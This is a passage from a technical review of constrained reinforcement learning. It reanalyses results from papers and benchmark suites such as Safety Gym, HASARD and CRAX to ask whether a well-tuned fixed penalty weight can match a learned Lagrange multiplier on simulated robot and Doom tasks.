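| HalfCheetah | 2,989.5 (37.8%) | 2,462.3 (40.8%) | −0.4 (13.9%) | −2.4 (13.9%) | 1,547.1 (26.7%) |
| Ant | 1,313.1 (36.7%) | 1,233.5 (35.9%) | 1,012.2 (16.6%) | 957.2 (16.7%) | 1,031.5 (15.2%) |

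They concluded that RCPO met the limit, or nearly did, on every task, and that on every task except Walker2d it outperformed the constant weights that met the limit. They concede in a footnote that the Hopper result is unclear. They also state that results are valid only at or below the limit, and by that rule RCPO has valid results only on Swimmer, Humanoid and Ant.

On Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, torque was well above the 25% limit at a weight of 0.00001 and well below it at 0.1. Those weights differ by a factor of 10,000, and a designer tuning by hand would try something in between. On Swimmer, the weight that would just meet the limit lies between 0.1 and 100, a thousandfold gap. RCPO's return of 72.7 is far better than the 11.7 at a weight of 100, but a weight of 1 or 10 might also have done much better than 11.7. Humanoid is harder to explain by the gaps between weights alone, because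 the penalty barely affected torque at any weight.

The table also shows roughly how noisy the results are. A weight of 0.00001 should make almost no difference, yet on both Swimmer and Hopper the return at that weight is about a third lower than with no penalty. This is most likely due to chance differences between runs, so RCPO's 2% lead over the weight of 0.1 on Ant is too small to show that RCPO does better.

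The torque budget does not appear to be binding on Walker2d, since the agent trained on reward alone used 24.6% torque and earned more than five times RCPO's return. A constrained algorithm that worked as intended should have found a policy at least that good.

Bohez and colleagues first compared agents trained with their constrained method against agents trained on the standard reward in three benchmark tasks. That reward already includes a bonus for gentle control. When a simulated humanoid had to stand still, the constrained agent used 80% less control effort and earned about the same reward. This comparison tested only the default bonus weight, so it doesn't show how other weights would have performed.

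### One weight for several tasks

These papers also claim that a weight suited to one task may not suit the next, and the coarse grid weakens this claim less. Tessler and colleagues illustrate it by contrasting Ant with Swimmer. A weight of 0.1 appears to succeed on Ant, with a return of about 1,000, but a robot could get about that much by standing still, because the standard Ant task gives 1 point for every step the robot stays upright, for up to 1,000 steps. Raising the weight to 100 hardly changes the torque or the return, which is consistent with the robot standing still.

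Swimmer and HalfCheetah are better evidence that tasks need different weights. At a weight of 0.1, Swimmer still exceeds the torque limit, while HalfCheetah no longer earns any reward. If a penalty's effect always grows with its weight, Swimmer needs a weight above 0.1 and HalfCheetah needs one below it, so even a finer grid would not contain a weight that works for both. The result still needs repeating with a known number of seeds. It also contradicts Tessler and colleagues' explanation that tasks with higher returns need larger weights. Without a penalty, HalfCheetah's return is more than 30 times Swimmer's, yet by this reasoning it needs the smaller weight.

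The best weight can change even within one task. Bohez and colleagues trained a single walking agent to follow target speeds from 0 to 0.5 metres per second. With a weight of 0.001, the robot walked at exactly 0.1 m/s when that was the target but was too slow when the target was 0.5, reaching only 0.4. With a weight of 0.0003, it reached 0.51 m/s for the target of 0.5 but was too fast when the target was 0.1, walking at 0.31. A weight between the two might be a tolerable compromise. The constrained agent, which learned a different multiplier for each target, stayed within 0.05 m/s of every target in the training range. At 0.6 m/s, outside that range, it was too slow and its power use more than doubled.

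The evidence from Calian and colleagues is weaker than their description suggests. They write that the performance of fixed weights fluctuates drastically across tasks. Of the four weights they tested, 1 was indeed the best on two walking tasks and disastrous on cartpole, where a cart has to swing up a pole and balance it. But 0.1 was the best or close to the best on every task. One reason may be that all four tasks have the same maximum return of 1,000, whereas unpenalised returns in the torque experiment ranged from under 100 to over 3,000.

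### Agents that missed their own best policy

A fixed penalty can also fail because training does not find the policy that scores best under that penalty. Bohez and colleagues' main experiment is unusually good evidence of this.

The researchers trained a simulated Minitaur robot to cross rough terrain. The reward was its forward speed, and the cost was the power used by its motors plus a penalty when its legs hit its body. The constrained agent had to minimise cost while keeping its speed above a lower limit, which reverses the usual roles of reward and cost. The researchers trained separate agents for five target speeds. They clipped the fixed-penalty agents' reward at the target speed, so walking faster did not increase it.

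Without clipping, the robot stood still under the largest weight and travelled to the end of the course at about 1.25 m/s under the three smaller ones. This resembles the altered three-policy example, in which the preferred policy jumps from fast to idle. The largest weight is three times the next largest, so a weight between them could still produce a moderate speed. With clipping, a weight of 0.001 brought the robot within 0.13 m/s of every target. This change to the reward therefore solved much of the problem without a learned multiplier.

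The constrained agents still did better at most speeds. For targets from 0.2 to 0.5 m/s, they used 32% to 49% less power than agents trained with a penalty weight of 0.001, which came closest to the target or tied for closest. At 0.1 m/s, the constrained agent used more power than the fixed-penalty agent (127 watts compared with 104), although the fixed-penalty robot fell just short of the target speed.

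A short calculation suggests that a finer grid is unlikely to close the gap. The clipped objective is the speed, capped at the target, minus w times the power. The next table gives its value for three of the agents trained for a target of 0.5 m/s.

| Agent | Speed | Power | Score at w = 0.001 | Score at w = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with w = 0.003 | 0 m/s | 61 W | −0.06 | −0.18 |
| Trained with w = 0.001 | 0.63 m/s | 251 W | 0.25 | −0.25 |
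| Constrained | 0.55 m/s | 143 W | 0.36 | 0.07 |

The constrained agent has the highest score at both weights. The scores are approximate, because they use average speeds and assume that the training penalty was measured in watts like the reported results, but the margins are wide. This means that neither fixed-penalty agent had found the best policy for its own objective, and the one trained with a weight of 0.003 would have scored higher if it had got up and walked.

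The constrained agent has an advantage over one with a constant weight because it can change the weight during training. It starts with almost all the weight on speed, so it learns to walk first. Once it exceeds the target speed, the weight shifts towards saving power. The comparison does not isolate the effect of this shift, though, because the constrained agent also learns a separate multiplier for each situation the robot encounters. When Bohez and colleagues used a single multiplier instead, the robot swung between walking too slowly and too fast before it settled.

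Training can also break down when the penalty is very large. In tests by Calian and colleagues, a simulated humanoid trained with a weight of 100 earned a return of 1.3 out of a possible 1,000. It also exceeded its cost budget by an average of 0.62, as much as an agent trained with no penalty. The humanoid in the torque experiment likewise used slightly more torque at a weight of 100 than without a penalty, while its return fell from 617 to 119. In theory, raising the weight never raises the cost of the best policy, but these agents lost reward without becoming safer. The results support the warning by Ray and colleagues that too severe a penalty may stop an agent from learning anything.

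### A fixed weight ahead of a learned multiplier

The experiments by Calian and colleagues were the largest of the four and the least favourable to the ordinary Lagrangian method. All their agents used D4PG, an RL algorithm that learns from stored experience. One constrained version used an ordinary multiplier that started at zero. The other, MetaL, also adjusted the multiplier's step size during training to make the agent's predictions of future reward and cost more accurate.

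The researchers deliberately included some budgets that were impossible to meet, because people who set limits for real systems often get them wrong. Their main score was the return minus 1,000 times the average amount by which the agent exceeded its budget.

| Task | w = 0.1 | w = 1 | Ordinary Lagrangian | MetaL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 649 | 163 | 504 | 657 |
| Humanoid | 258 | 196 | −170 | 383 |
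| Quadruped | 818 | 837 | 773 | 828 |
| Walker | 840 | 851 | 807 | 843 |
| Average | 641 | 512 | 479 | 678 |

A constant weight of 0.1 beat the ordinary Lagrangian method on every task. The scoring rule explains only part of this. Averaged over all the tests, a weight of 1 gave a higher return than the Lagrangian method, 684 against 648, and both exceeded their budgets by 0.17. Weights of 10 and 100 had average scores of only 209 and 119.

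Calian and colleagues concluded that MetaL outperformed all the baselines, and on average it did. It beat the best single penalty weight by 37 points. Choosing the better weight for each task would cut the lead to 29 points, all from the humanoid task. On the other three tasks, the chosen weights average 779 and MetaL averages 776. This comparison somewhat favors the fixed penalty because the weights were chosen after the results were known.

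However, the grid of fixed penalty weights was poorly chosen. The best weight on cartpole and the humanoid was 0.1, the smallest one tried. On cartpole, every weight from 1 upwards kept the agent within its budget, but the agent earned a return of only about 160, compared with 855 at 0.1. The most promising weights for cartpole probably lie between 0.1 and 1, and those for the humanoid could also lie below 0.1. Supporting the claim that MetaL beats a tuned penalty would require testing weights in those ranges.

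The impossible budgets account for much of the Lagrangian method's poor results. When no policy can meet the budget, the multiplier keeps rising and the agent sacrifices its return without reaching the target. In the easiest setting, which had the loosest budgets, the ordinary Lagrangian method performed about as well as MetaL, while a fixed weight of 0.1 failed completely on the humanoid. For a designer who is confident that the budget is achievable, the results from that setting are more relevant than the averages.

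When the cartpole budget was impossible to meet, MetaL avoided the collapse because its step size shrank towards zero and the multiplier settled on one value. Calian and colleagues explain that the algorithm then maximises return for an "almost" fixed multiplier. In effect, MetaL settled on a penalty weight early in training and kept it.

### Penalties and correction layers

Besides the CPO test, Ray and colleagues cite two papers as practical evidence of the problems with penalties. Both propose methods that correct individual actions rather than adjust a multiplier to meet a cost budget.

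In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) aimed for no violations, even during training. They added a "safety layer" that predicts the effect of each proposed action and, if necessary, changes it by the smallest amount that keeps the agent away from a boundary. Their baseline agent instead lost reward whenever it came too close to a boundary. They set this penalty to match the scale of the reward, at 1 in two tasks with a ball and 1,000 in two tasks with a spaceship. They varied only the width of the penalised margin, testing six values with 10 seeds each. The best width differed between tasks and followed no clear pattern. Because they did not vary the size of the penalty within a task, the experiment cannot show whether a suitable penalty is hard to find.

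At every margin, a significant share of the penalised agents' test episodes during training ended in a violation, whereas the safety layer had none in any of its runs. However, the layer had already been trained before RL began. Dalal and colleagues trained it on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, ending an episode early if the agent crossed a boundary. The result gives no reason to expect fewer violations from a Lagrangian method than from a fixed penalty, because agents with a learned multiplier also have to encounter unsafe events to learn about them.

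The other paper, *OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017), presents a similar layer for robots that reach towards a target. The layer prevents unsafe actions by replacing each one with the closest safe action, and a penalty during training discourages the network from proposing them. According to *Resource Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Pham and colleagues found that learning from the layer's gradient alone was inefficient because the network's early proposals were very far from any safe action, so they also shaped the reward.

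## What do the benchmark suites show?

The early comparisons each covered a handful of tasks, which the inventors of the constrained algorithms usually picked. A benchmark suite is a larger set of tasks that anyone can run under the same rules, so it should give a fairer picture. But the best-known suites for constrained RL, Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium, have no fixed-penalty baseline. Two newer suites, HASARD and CRAX, include one, though their main experiments use the same penalty weight on every task.

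### Rankings without a fixed penalty

Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues' suite, has 18 tasks with safety costs. Three simulated robots (a point, a car and a four-legged "Doggo") travel to goals, press buttons or push a box, at two levels of hazard density. The researchers trained each algorithm with three seeds per task and scaled the results against a PPO agent trained on reward alone. A scaled return of 1 matches the PPO agent's return. A scaled violation of 1 means exceeding the cost budget of 25 by as much as the PPO agent did, and 0 means staying within the budget.

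| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Return, level 1 | Return, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.354 | 0.126 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.509 | 0.153 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.946 | 0.621 |

Ray and colleagues rank every agent that exceeds the budget below every agent that meets it, so the Lagrangian methods beat CPO despite their much lower returns. They attribute CPO's violations to approximation errors and note that the result contradicts the ranking in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. They left out the failure predictor that CPO's inventors had used, and they caution that their hand-tuned settings may not reflect any algorithm's best performance.

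These results include no fixed-penalty baseline, so they don't show whether a moderate penalty would have achieved a return above 0.24 at the same level of safety. On Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian's average return was 0.0. A fixed penalty large enough to stop the robot moving could presumably have matched that.

Safety-Gymnasium, which Ji and colleagues developed from Safety Gym, comes with a library of 16 algorithms but also lacks a fixed-penalty baseline. The next table shows how often each constrained algorithm's final cost was within the budget of 25 on the 20 easier navigation tasks and on six tasks in which a robot runs under a speed limit.

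| Algorithm | Navigation (of 20) | Speed limit (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14 | 5 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 8 | 4 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 9 | 6 |
| RCPO | 7 | 6 |
| CPO | 8 | 6 |
| PCPO | 9 | 6 |
| CUP | 11 | 6 |
| FOCOPS | 7 | 5 |

Ji and colleagues' results include four cases in which an algorithm exceeded the speed limit, one by less than 1% of the budget, although they write that every algorithm met the limits. CPO, PCPO and CUP met them in every case. No algorithm reliably met the budget in navigation, where the layout is random. PPO-Lagrangian met the budget most often, but its cost varied more during training than CPO's and was far above or far below the limit more of the time. PID control reduced the time spent far above the limit.

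On the legged robots, Ant and Doggo, even the best constrained algorithms left much room for improvement. On the easier Goal task, an Ant trained on reward alone had a return of 82 and a cost of 45. If a designer ran this agent in 55% of episodes and kept the robot switched off in the rest, the average return would be 45 and the average cost 25, which meets the budget, assuming a motionless robot earns nothing and touches no hazards. The best return from a constrained algorithm that met the budget was 23. The same approach also gives a higher return on Doggo, 19 against 13, but a lower one on the three simpler robots. Few designers would want to run a robot this way, but it is a valid solution to the constrained problem.

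Results also depend on the software implementation. Ji and colleagues compared their versions of several algorithms with older ones. On a humanoid with a speed limit, PPO-Lagrangian earned 72% of the reward-only agent's return in their version and 7% in an older one, and both versions met the budget. Because implementations can differ this much, comparing a fixed penalty from one suite with a constrained algorithm from another would reveal very little.

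A third suite, *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025), covers industrial planning rather than robots. It turns nine problems into RL tasks, including scheduling power stations and blending chemicals. The aim was to find where safe RL algorithms fail on tightly constrained problems, not to test whether a penalty could replace them. Still, although the suite was designed for constrained algorithms, it handles some failures with fixed penalties. In the power-station task, an electricity shortage incurs a fixed penalty in the reward, while changing a generator's output too quickly counts as a cost. In a task about where to build new generators, an electricity shortage counts as a cost instead.

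### One weight for six Doom tasks

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) introduces six tasks in the video game Doom, each with three levels of difficulty. The agent sees only the screen.

- In Armament Burden, it delivers weapons and incurs a cost for carrying too much.
- In Volcanic Venture, it collects items while avoiding lava.
- In Precipice Plunge, it climbs down into a cave without injuring itself.
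- In Remedy Rush, it picks up health items among harmful ones.
- In Collateral Damage, it fires rockets at enemies who stand near neutral characters.
- In Detonator's Dilemma, it shoots explosive barrels as neutral characters wander past.

The researchers trained each agent for 500 million steps with five seeds. Their fixed-penalty baseline was PPO with a penalty weight of 1.0, which they say they chose "arbitrarily". This baseline had the highest reward of any safe agent in two of the 18 combinations of task and level. On the easiest level of Precipice Plunge, it earned 237.7 with almost no injuries, compared with 231.5 for the PID-Lagrangian method. On the second level of Armament Burden, it earned 7.6 against 5.5, while the agent trained on reward alone earned 4.2. Overloading slows the agent down, so the penalty may have helped it learn the task itself.

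The fixed-penalty agent's costs are in the next table. The budgets are inferred from the values near which both Lagrangian methods usually settled.

| Task | Budget | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 50 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 0.05 |
| Volcanic Venture | 50 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 14.8 |
| Precipice Plunge | 50 | 0.7 | 61.2 | 6.6 |
| Remedy Rush | 5 | 6.8 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Collateral Damage | 5 | 24.0 | 8.2 | 1.4 |
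| Detonator's Dilemma | 5 | 8.5 | 15.6 | 19.8 |

If Ray and colleagues' objection to penalties is right, a weight chosen without trial runs should usually miss the budget. Here it always did, with a cost either less than a third of the budget or more than 20% above it. Some of the agents that stayed under budget also earned almost no reward. On the hardest version of Remedy Rush, the fixed-penalty agent earned 0.01, while the PID-Lagrangian agent earned 13.5 at a cost of 5.1.

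The researchers also ran a version with a budget of zero, in which any violation ends the episode or wipes out much of the agent's progress. Since cost cannot be negative, PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier can never fall, so the method amounts to a penalty that keeps growing. Neither it nor the fixed penalty had a clear advantage in this setting. Both earned almost no reward on four of the six tasks. On Armament Burden, the fixed penalty earned 5.2 at a cost of 0.03, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 0.01. On Precipice Plunge, PPO-Lagrangian earned 194 and the fixed penalty 37.

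### What other weights do

Tomilin and colleagues then tried four weights on the easiest level of each task. Each cell gives the reported reward, then the cost. The first and last results columns are from the main experiment.

| Task | Reward only | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 | PID-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 9.7 (109.3) | 16.4 (9.1) | 3.9 (1.6) | 0.1 (0.1) | 0.0 (0.0) | 9.0 (49.8) |
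| Volcanic Venture | 51.6 (172.9) | 128.6 (92.2) | 42.3 (19.1) | 25.9 (6.0) | 17.6 (2.1) | 45.2 (50.5) |
| Precipice Plunge | 243.4 (475.6) | 609.7 (408.4) | 441.6 (399.1) | 196.9 (2.3) | 203.5 (1.2) | 231.5 (43.9) |
| Remedy Rush | 50.8 (52.4) | 94.9 (50.5) | 57.0 (23.1) | 18.3 (6.0) | 0.0 (0.0) | 38.2 (4.9) |
| Collateral Damage | 78.6 (41.1) | 109.6 (41.3) | 86.7 (33.2) | 64.8 (24.6) | 30.4 (8.6) | 43.3 (5.0) |
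| Detonator's Dilemma | 29.7 (14.3) | 35.3 (13.3) | 27.9 (10.3) | 18.4 (6.4) | 0.6 (0.2) | 26.5 (5.3) |

The rewards at a weight of 1 call for caution because they differ from those in the main experiment, which used the same weight on the same tasks. The reward is 0.1 rather than 5.5 on Armament Burden, and 18.4 rather than 27.6 on Detonator's Dilemma. The researchers do not explain the difference.

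At a weight of 0.1, the rewards are also higher than those of the agent trained on reward alone, which is implausible on all six tasks at once. A calculation error would explain this. Recovering the original reward from a penalised one requires adding back the cost multiplied by the weight w. If the researchers added back the full cost at every weight, the reported rewards would be too high by (1 − w) × cost. Subtracting this amount brings Precipice Plunge down to 242 at both 0.1 and 0.5, just under the reward-only agent's 243, and brings every other reward below that of the reward-only agent. This explanation is a guess, but it fits all six tasks, and the comparisons below use the corrected values.

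On Armament Burden, a penalty weight of 0.1 gives a reward of 8.2, about 9% less than the PID-Lagrangian method, and incurs less than a fifth of that method's cost. A weight below 0.1 might close the gap in reward. On Volcanic Venture, the budget of 50 falls between the costs at weights of 0.1 and 0.5, so some weight in that range would probably meet it. These two tasks suggest that a fixed penalty can meet a safety budget, contrary to Tomilin and colleagues' conclusion that it "cannot satisfy a given safety budget".

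The other three tasks with a gradual trade-off favour the constraint. On Remedy Rush, a weight of 1 gives less than half the PID-Lagrangian reward at a higher cost, and a weight of 2 gives an agent that does nothing. In the main experiment, the same weight gives a reward of 28.2, which is better but still below the PID-Lagrangian reward. On Collateral Damage, even a weight of 2 leaves the cost above the budget, and the corrected reward is 39, compared with 43 for the PID-Lagrangian method. On Detonator's Dilemma, a weight of 1 is slightly too unsafe and a weight of 2 leaves the agent almost idle, so the useful range must lie between them.

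Precipice Plunge has no gradual trade-off between reward and cost. Its cost drops from 399 to 2 when the penalty weight w rises from 0.5 to 1, and the game's rules explain why. Each unit of depth earns 0.05, and each unit of a fall beyond the first 96 removes 0.1 health. The reward-only agent's scores match those of a single leap to the bottom. With a penalty, lengthening such a leap by one unit adds 0.05 and subtracts 0.1 × w, so an agent that has learned to leap benefits from a slightly shorter leap only if w is above 0.5.

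The stairs are nevertheless the better choice at much lower weights. In the main experiment, the fixed-penalty agent earned 237.7 at a cost of 0.7. That beats the leap at any weight above about 0.012, so the agents trained at 0.1 and 0.5 missed a far better policy. Discounting may partly explain this. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 decisions away counts for 37% of its value, which favours a leap that earns its reward immediately.

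### One weight for eight robot tasks

CRAX, by Tomilin and colleagues, has the same lead author as the Doom suite, but here the researchers went back to simulated robots. In three tasks, a point robot travels to goals, pushes a block to a goal or circles inside a boundary. In the others, an arm reaches for a target, a walker steps around hazards, a humanoid runs under a speed limit or moves beneath a low ceiling, and a six-legged spider walks with certain feet off the ground. Each task has three levels, and the budget is always 25. The researchers used ten seeds and again gave the fixed penalty a weight of 1.0.

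The fixed penalty met the budget in 88% of tasks on level 1, 38% on level 2 and 25% on level 3. PPO-Lagrangian met it in 88%, 100% and 100%. The next table gives the return and then the cost for both methods.

| Task | Penalty, level 1 | Penalty, level 2 | Penalty, level 3 | PPO-Lag., level 1 | PPO-Lag., level 2 | PPO-Lag., level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 27.1 (10.2) | 23.5 (50.2) | 14.8 (87.5) | 34.3 (24.9) | 16.7 (7.3) | 7.0 (18.8) |
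| Point Push | 26.9 (150.8) | 40.1 (333.0) | 39.5 (418.0) | 26.6 (17.6) | 10.9 (24.4) | 5.8 (24.9) |
| Point Circle | 103.8 (11.9) | 82.8 (9.3) | 80.8 (38.1) | 89.9 (25.3) | 64.5 (24.2) | 53.5 (18.7) |
| Reacher Reach | 82.6 (19.8) | 144.9 (51.4) | 78.6 (36.4) | 100.2 (23.9) | 66.6 (24.9) | 18.5 (23.1) |
| Walker Pathway | 7,164 (7.8) | 5,121 (7.8) | 4,303 (8.9) | 8,974 (16.6) | 6,823 (20.0) | 2,076 (14.8) |
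| Humanoid Velocity | 2,221 (1.0) | 1,542 (0.4) | 887 (1.5) | 2,443 (12.0) | 1,594 (13.9) | 844 (14.5) |
| Humanoid Height | 3,874 (15.0) | 3,657 (33.8) | 3,754 (57.5) | 2,793 (6.4) | 1,703 (5.5) | 1,984 (6.2) |
| Spider Lift | 8.6 (23.0) | 16.3 (56.7) | 17.5 (115.8) | 15.5 (9.6) | 4.9 (8.8) | 0.0 (1.4) |

As in the Doom tasks, an untuned penalty weight rarely brought the cost near the budget. The cost was between 20 and 30 in only one of the 24 cases with the fixed penalty, compared with nine with PPO-Lagrangian. PPO-Lagrangian's cost also tracked the budget when the researchers changed it to 15 or 35, as it had in Doom. A designer using a fixed penalty would have to search for a new weight each time the budget changed.

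But the fixed penalty was often competitive when it met the cost budget. It did so in 12 cases, and in five of them it earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian: Point Circle on levels 1 and 2, Humanoid Height on level 1, and Walker Pathway and Humanoid Velocity on level 3. On Point Circle level 2, it earned 82.8 at a cost of 9.3, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 64.5 at a cost of 24.2. PPO-Lagrangian's constraint permitted the safer, higher-reward policy, but training did not find it.

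One of the five is probably not a real advantage for the penalty. On the first level of Humanoid Height, even the agent trained on reward alone stayed within the budget. PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier started at zero, and Tomilin and colleagues report that the agent never exceeded the budget during training, so the multiplier should have stayed at or near zero. PPO-Lagrangian was then optimizing the same objective as ordinary PPO, yet it earned 2,793 and PPO earned 5,230. Most of that gap came from something other than the weight on cost, either chance or a detail of the program. The fixed penalty's 3,874 falls between the two, so it is weak evidence about penalties.

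PPO-Lagrangian is also a fairly weak baseline. It was the safest method but had the highest safe return in only two of the 24 cases, both on level 1. P3O had the highest in eight and FOCOPS in six. The fixed penalty had the highest in one, Walker Pathway on level 3, where it earned about twice as much as the best safe constrained agent. In a separate experiment on that task, constrained agents did better when they started from a policy already trained on reward alone. They may therefore have struggled with learning to walk rather than with weighing cost correctly.

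### Why one weight fails as hazards multiply

A fixed penalty weight reduces the reward for each unsafe event but doesn't limit the total cost, as a budget does. Suppose each barrel an agent shoots earns a reward of 1 and adds an average cost of 0.4. With a penalty weight of 1, every barrel is still worth 0.6, so the agent shoots as many as it can, whether that means five barrels at a total cost of 2 or 50 at a total cost of 20. A cost budget of 5 would allow only 12 barrels.

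In Detonator's Dilemma, the number of barrels doubles from 10 to 20 between level 1 and level 3, and more kinds of neutral character roam the map at higher speeds. The fixed-penalty agent's reward rose from 27.6 to 50.0 and its cost from 8.5 to 19.8. PPO-Lagrangian kept its cost at about 5 on all three levels, and its reward stayed near 20.

Spider Lift has the same problem. The number of feet that must stay off the ground rises from two to four, so an ordinary step breaks more rules. The fixed-penalty agent's cost rose from 23 to 116 while its return doubled. All the constrained agents that met the budget on the hardest level did so because they had more or less stopped walking, and their returns were about zero.

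The right penalty weight also depends on how much reward the agent would lose by reducing its cost. On the hardest level of Humanoid Height, the fixed-penalty agent had a return of 3,754 and a cost of 57.5, so a weight of 1 subtracted less than 2% of its return. P3O's policy had a return of 2,753 and a cost of 5.4, so it would have the higher penalized return only at a weight above about 19. On Point Circle level 2, however, a weight of 1 kept the cost at 9.3, well below the budget.

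More hazards can also make the same weight too severe. Level 1 of Remedy Rush starts with 30 small health items and 40 harmful ones. Level 3 starts with 10 and 80, and the lights go out at intervals. There are also a few larger health packs, but an agent that wanders at random on level 3 will mostly pick up harmful items. Standing still scores zero, which is better than wandering, so the agent may stop exploring before it can tell the items apart. A Lagrangian agent whose multiplier starts at zero can learn to collect items before the penalty matters.

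Starting at zero does not entirely remove the difficulty. The PID-Lagrangian agent earned a reward of 18.8 on the hardest level of Remedy Rush when it trained on the three levels in order of difficulty, but only 6.7 when it trained for the same number of steps on that level alone. A human player earned 36.9 at a cost of 4.2, so a much higher reward was safely achievable.

### Failures that a better weight may not fix

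The choice of penalty weight explains only some of the fixed penalty's failures in CRAX. In seven of the 12 cases where the fixed penalty exceeded the cost budget, a constrained algorithm found a policy with a higher return and a cost below 25. On Point Push level 1, for example, FOCOPS earned a return of 64.3 at a cost of 24.4, while the fixed penalty earned 26.9 at a cost of 150.8. The FOCOPS policy has a higher penalized return at any positive weight, so the fixed-penalty agent failed to find the best policy for its own objective. Some of the agents trained by Bohez and colleagues failed in the same way.

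FOCOPS uses a different update rule, so PPO itself could explain the fixed penalty's weaker results. That is less likely on Point Goal, because P3O is a modified PPO and earned a reward of 64.1 at a cost of 23.4 on level 2, while PPO with a fixed penalty earned 23.5 at a cost of 50.2. PPO trained on reward alone earned only 30.0, so poor exploration seems to have limited PPO both with and without the penalty.

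The effective penalty weight is also uncertain. CRAX multiplies rewards by 0.1 during training, so the nominal weight of 1.0 may not apply to the returns it reports. But whatever the weight was, the fixed-penalty agent missed a better policy on at least one of two tasks. On Humanoid Velocity level 1, the reward-only agent's policy scores higher than the fixed-penalty agent's at any weight below 2.7. On Spider Lift level 3, PPO-Lagrangian's almost motionless policy scores higher than the fixed-penalty agent's at any weight above 0.15.

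In the other five cases, all on Spider Lift, Point Circle and Humanoid Height, the fixed penalty exceeded the budget but earned more reward than any safe agent. One would expect this from a penalty weight that is too low, and a higher one might have helped. CRAX has no penalty sweep to test this, and HASARD's covers only the easiest level of each task, so neither suite has results for other weights where the fixed penalty performed worst.

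The suites also don't show whether a fixed penalty leads to more unsafe events during training. CRAX measures violations over all of training for PPO-Lagrangian, PID-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS, but not for the fixed-penalty agent.

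## Does a well-tuned penalty match a learned multiplier?

Most of the fixed penalties described so far used weights that were arbitrary or far apart, so they may have lost only because nobody tried a better weight. Testing many closely spaced weights is fairer.

### Twenty-five weights on eight tasks

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) ran the densest sweep in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They first used four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, in which a point robot circles inside a boundary, travels to goals, presses buttons or pushes a box. In March 2026 they added four tasks in which a simulated robot runs under a speed limit. For each task they trained PPO agents at 25 constant weights from 0.1 to 10, with ten seeds per weight. Each weight was about 21% larger than the last, whereas neighbouring weights in the HASARD sweep differed by a factor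 of two to five.

They averaged return and cost over the last 5% of training and drew smoothed curves of both against the weight. They call the weight at which the cost curve crossed the budget the optimal weight. They then compared agents trained at that weight with agents trained by the ordinary Lagrangian method and by PID control.

On the original four tasks, the Lagrangian method matched the best constant weight in two (circle and goal) and beat it in the other two (button and push). The larger study's results are less favourable to the learned multiplier. The next table shows its results for the speed-limit tasks under strict and loose budgets. The last three columns each list return, then cost.

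| Task | Budget | Chosen weight | Constant weight | Lagrangian | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 25 | 1.11 | 1,292 (6.3) | 1,683 (24.5) | 1,444 (26.6) |
| Walker2d | 25 | 1.19 | 2,669 (3.0) | 3,128 (22.6) | 3,132 (29.8) |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 1.7 | 2,862 (4.8) | 2,746 (22.3) | 2,965 (16.8) |
| Ant | 25 | 1.28 | −2,602 (0.5) | 3,387 (27.8) | 3,332 (18.6) |
| Hopper | 400 | 0.07 | 1,980 (428.9) | 1,683 (357.8) | 1,713 (347.5) |
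| Walker2d | 400 | 0.53 | 4,334 (410.2) | 3,400 (381.7) | 4,089 (417.8) |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | 0.79 | 4,089 (283.8) | 2,940 (315.4) | 3,366 (387.0) |
| Ant | 400 | 0.61 | 4,023 (506.3) | 2,727 (323.5) | 2,204 (376.7) |

At a budget of 25, the learned multipliers look clearly better, but the constant weights they were compared with were too high. The Lagrangian method earned 30% more return than the constant weight on Hopper and 17% more on Walker2d, and on Ant the constant weight's average return was negative. A weight chosen to meet a budget of 25 should give a cost near 25, yet the constant-weight agents used at most about a quarter of their budget. Spoor and colleagues attribute such deviations to the smoothing of their curves. They also describe Hopper's trade-off curve as steep at costs below about 25, so a slightly lower weight could have recovered much of the missing return.

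At a cost budget of 400, the constant weights had the highest return on all four tasks but exceeded the budget on three. On the fourth, HalfCheetah, the constant weight also had a lower cost than either learned multiplier. On Walker2d, it exceeded the budget by less than 3%, and its return was 27% higher than the Lagrangian method's.

Mixing policies gives a rough estimate of the return that constant weights could have achieved on Hopper without exceeding the budget. Running the agent trained with a weight of 0.07 in about 93% of episodes and the one trained with a weight of 1.11 in the rest would give an average cost of 400 and an average return of about 1,930, compared with a return of 1,713 for the better of the two learned multipliers.

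At the loose budget, cost varied more with constant weights, with standard deviations between 199 and 428, compared with 35 to 191 for the Lagrangian method. Unlike a constant weight, a learned multiplier rises if a run turns out riskier than usual. The HalfCheetah agents trained with a constant weight had an average cost of 284 and a standard deviation of 428, so some of them may have been far over budget. Someone training a single agent to deploy would have reason to prefer the learned multiplier here, even at a lower average return.

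Spoor and colleagues also compared all three methods with the curve of return against cost that they had traced using constant weights. The methods generally came close to the curve, even when they missed their budgets, and none was best throughout. A learned multiplier therefore mostly reached trade-offs that some constant weight could also reach.

The clearest exception was the constant weight chosen for the button task, which gave a result far from the budget and well below the curve. Spoor and colleagues again attribute this to smoothing. The button task is one of the two where the learned multiplier originally won, so a poorly chosen weight may explain part of that win.

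### What "constant" means in this sweep

At a budget of 25, the weights chosen for the eight tasks range from 0.73 to 4.33. This sixfold range is surprisingly narrow for tasks whose returns run from tens to thousands, although Spoor and colleagues conclude that the best weight is highly task-dependent. If the weight multiplied the raw cost, one would expect tasks with large returns to need much larger weights.

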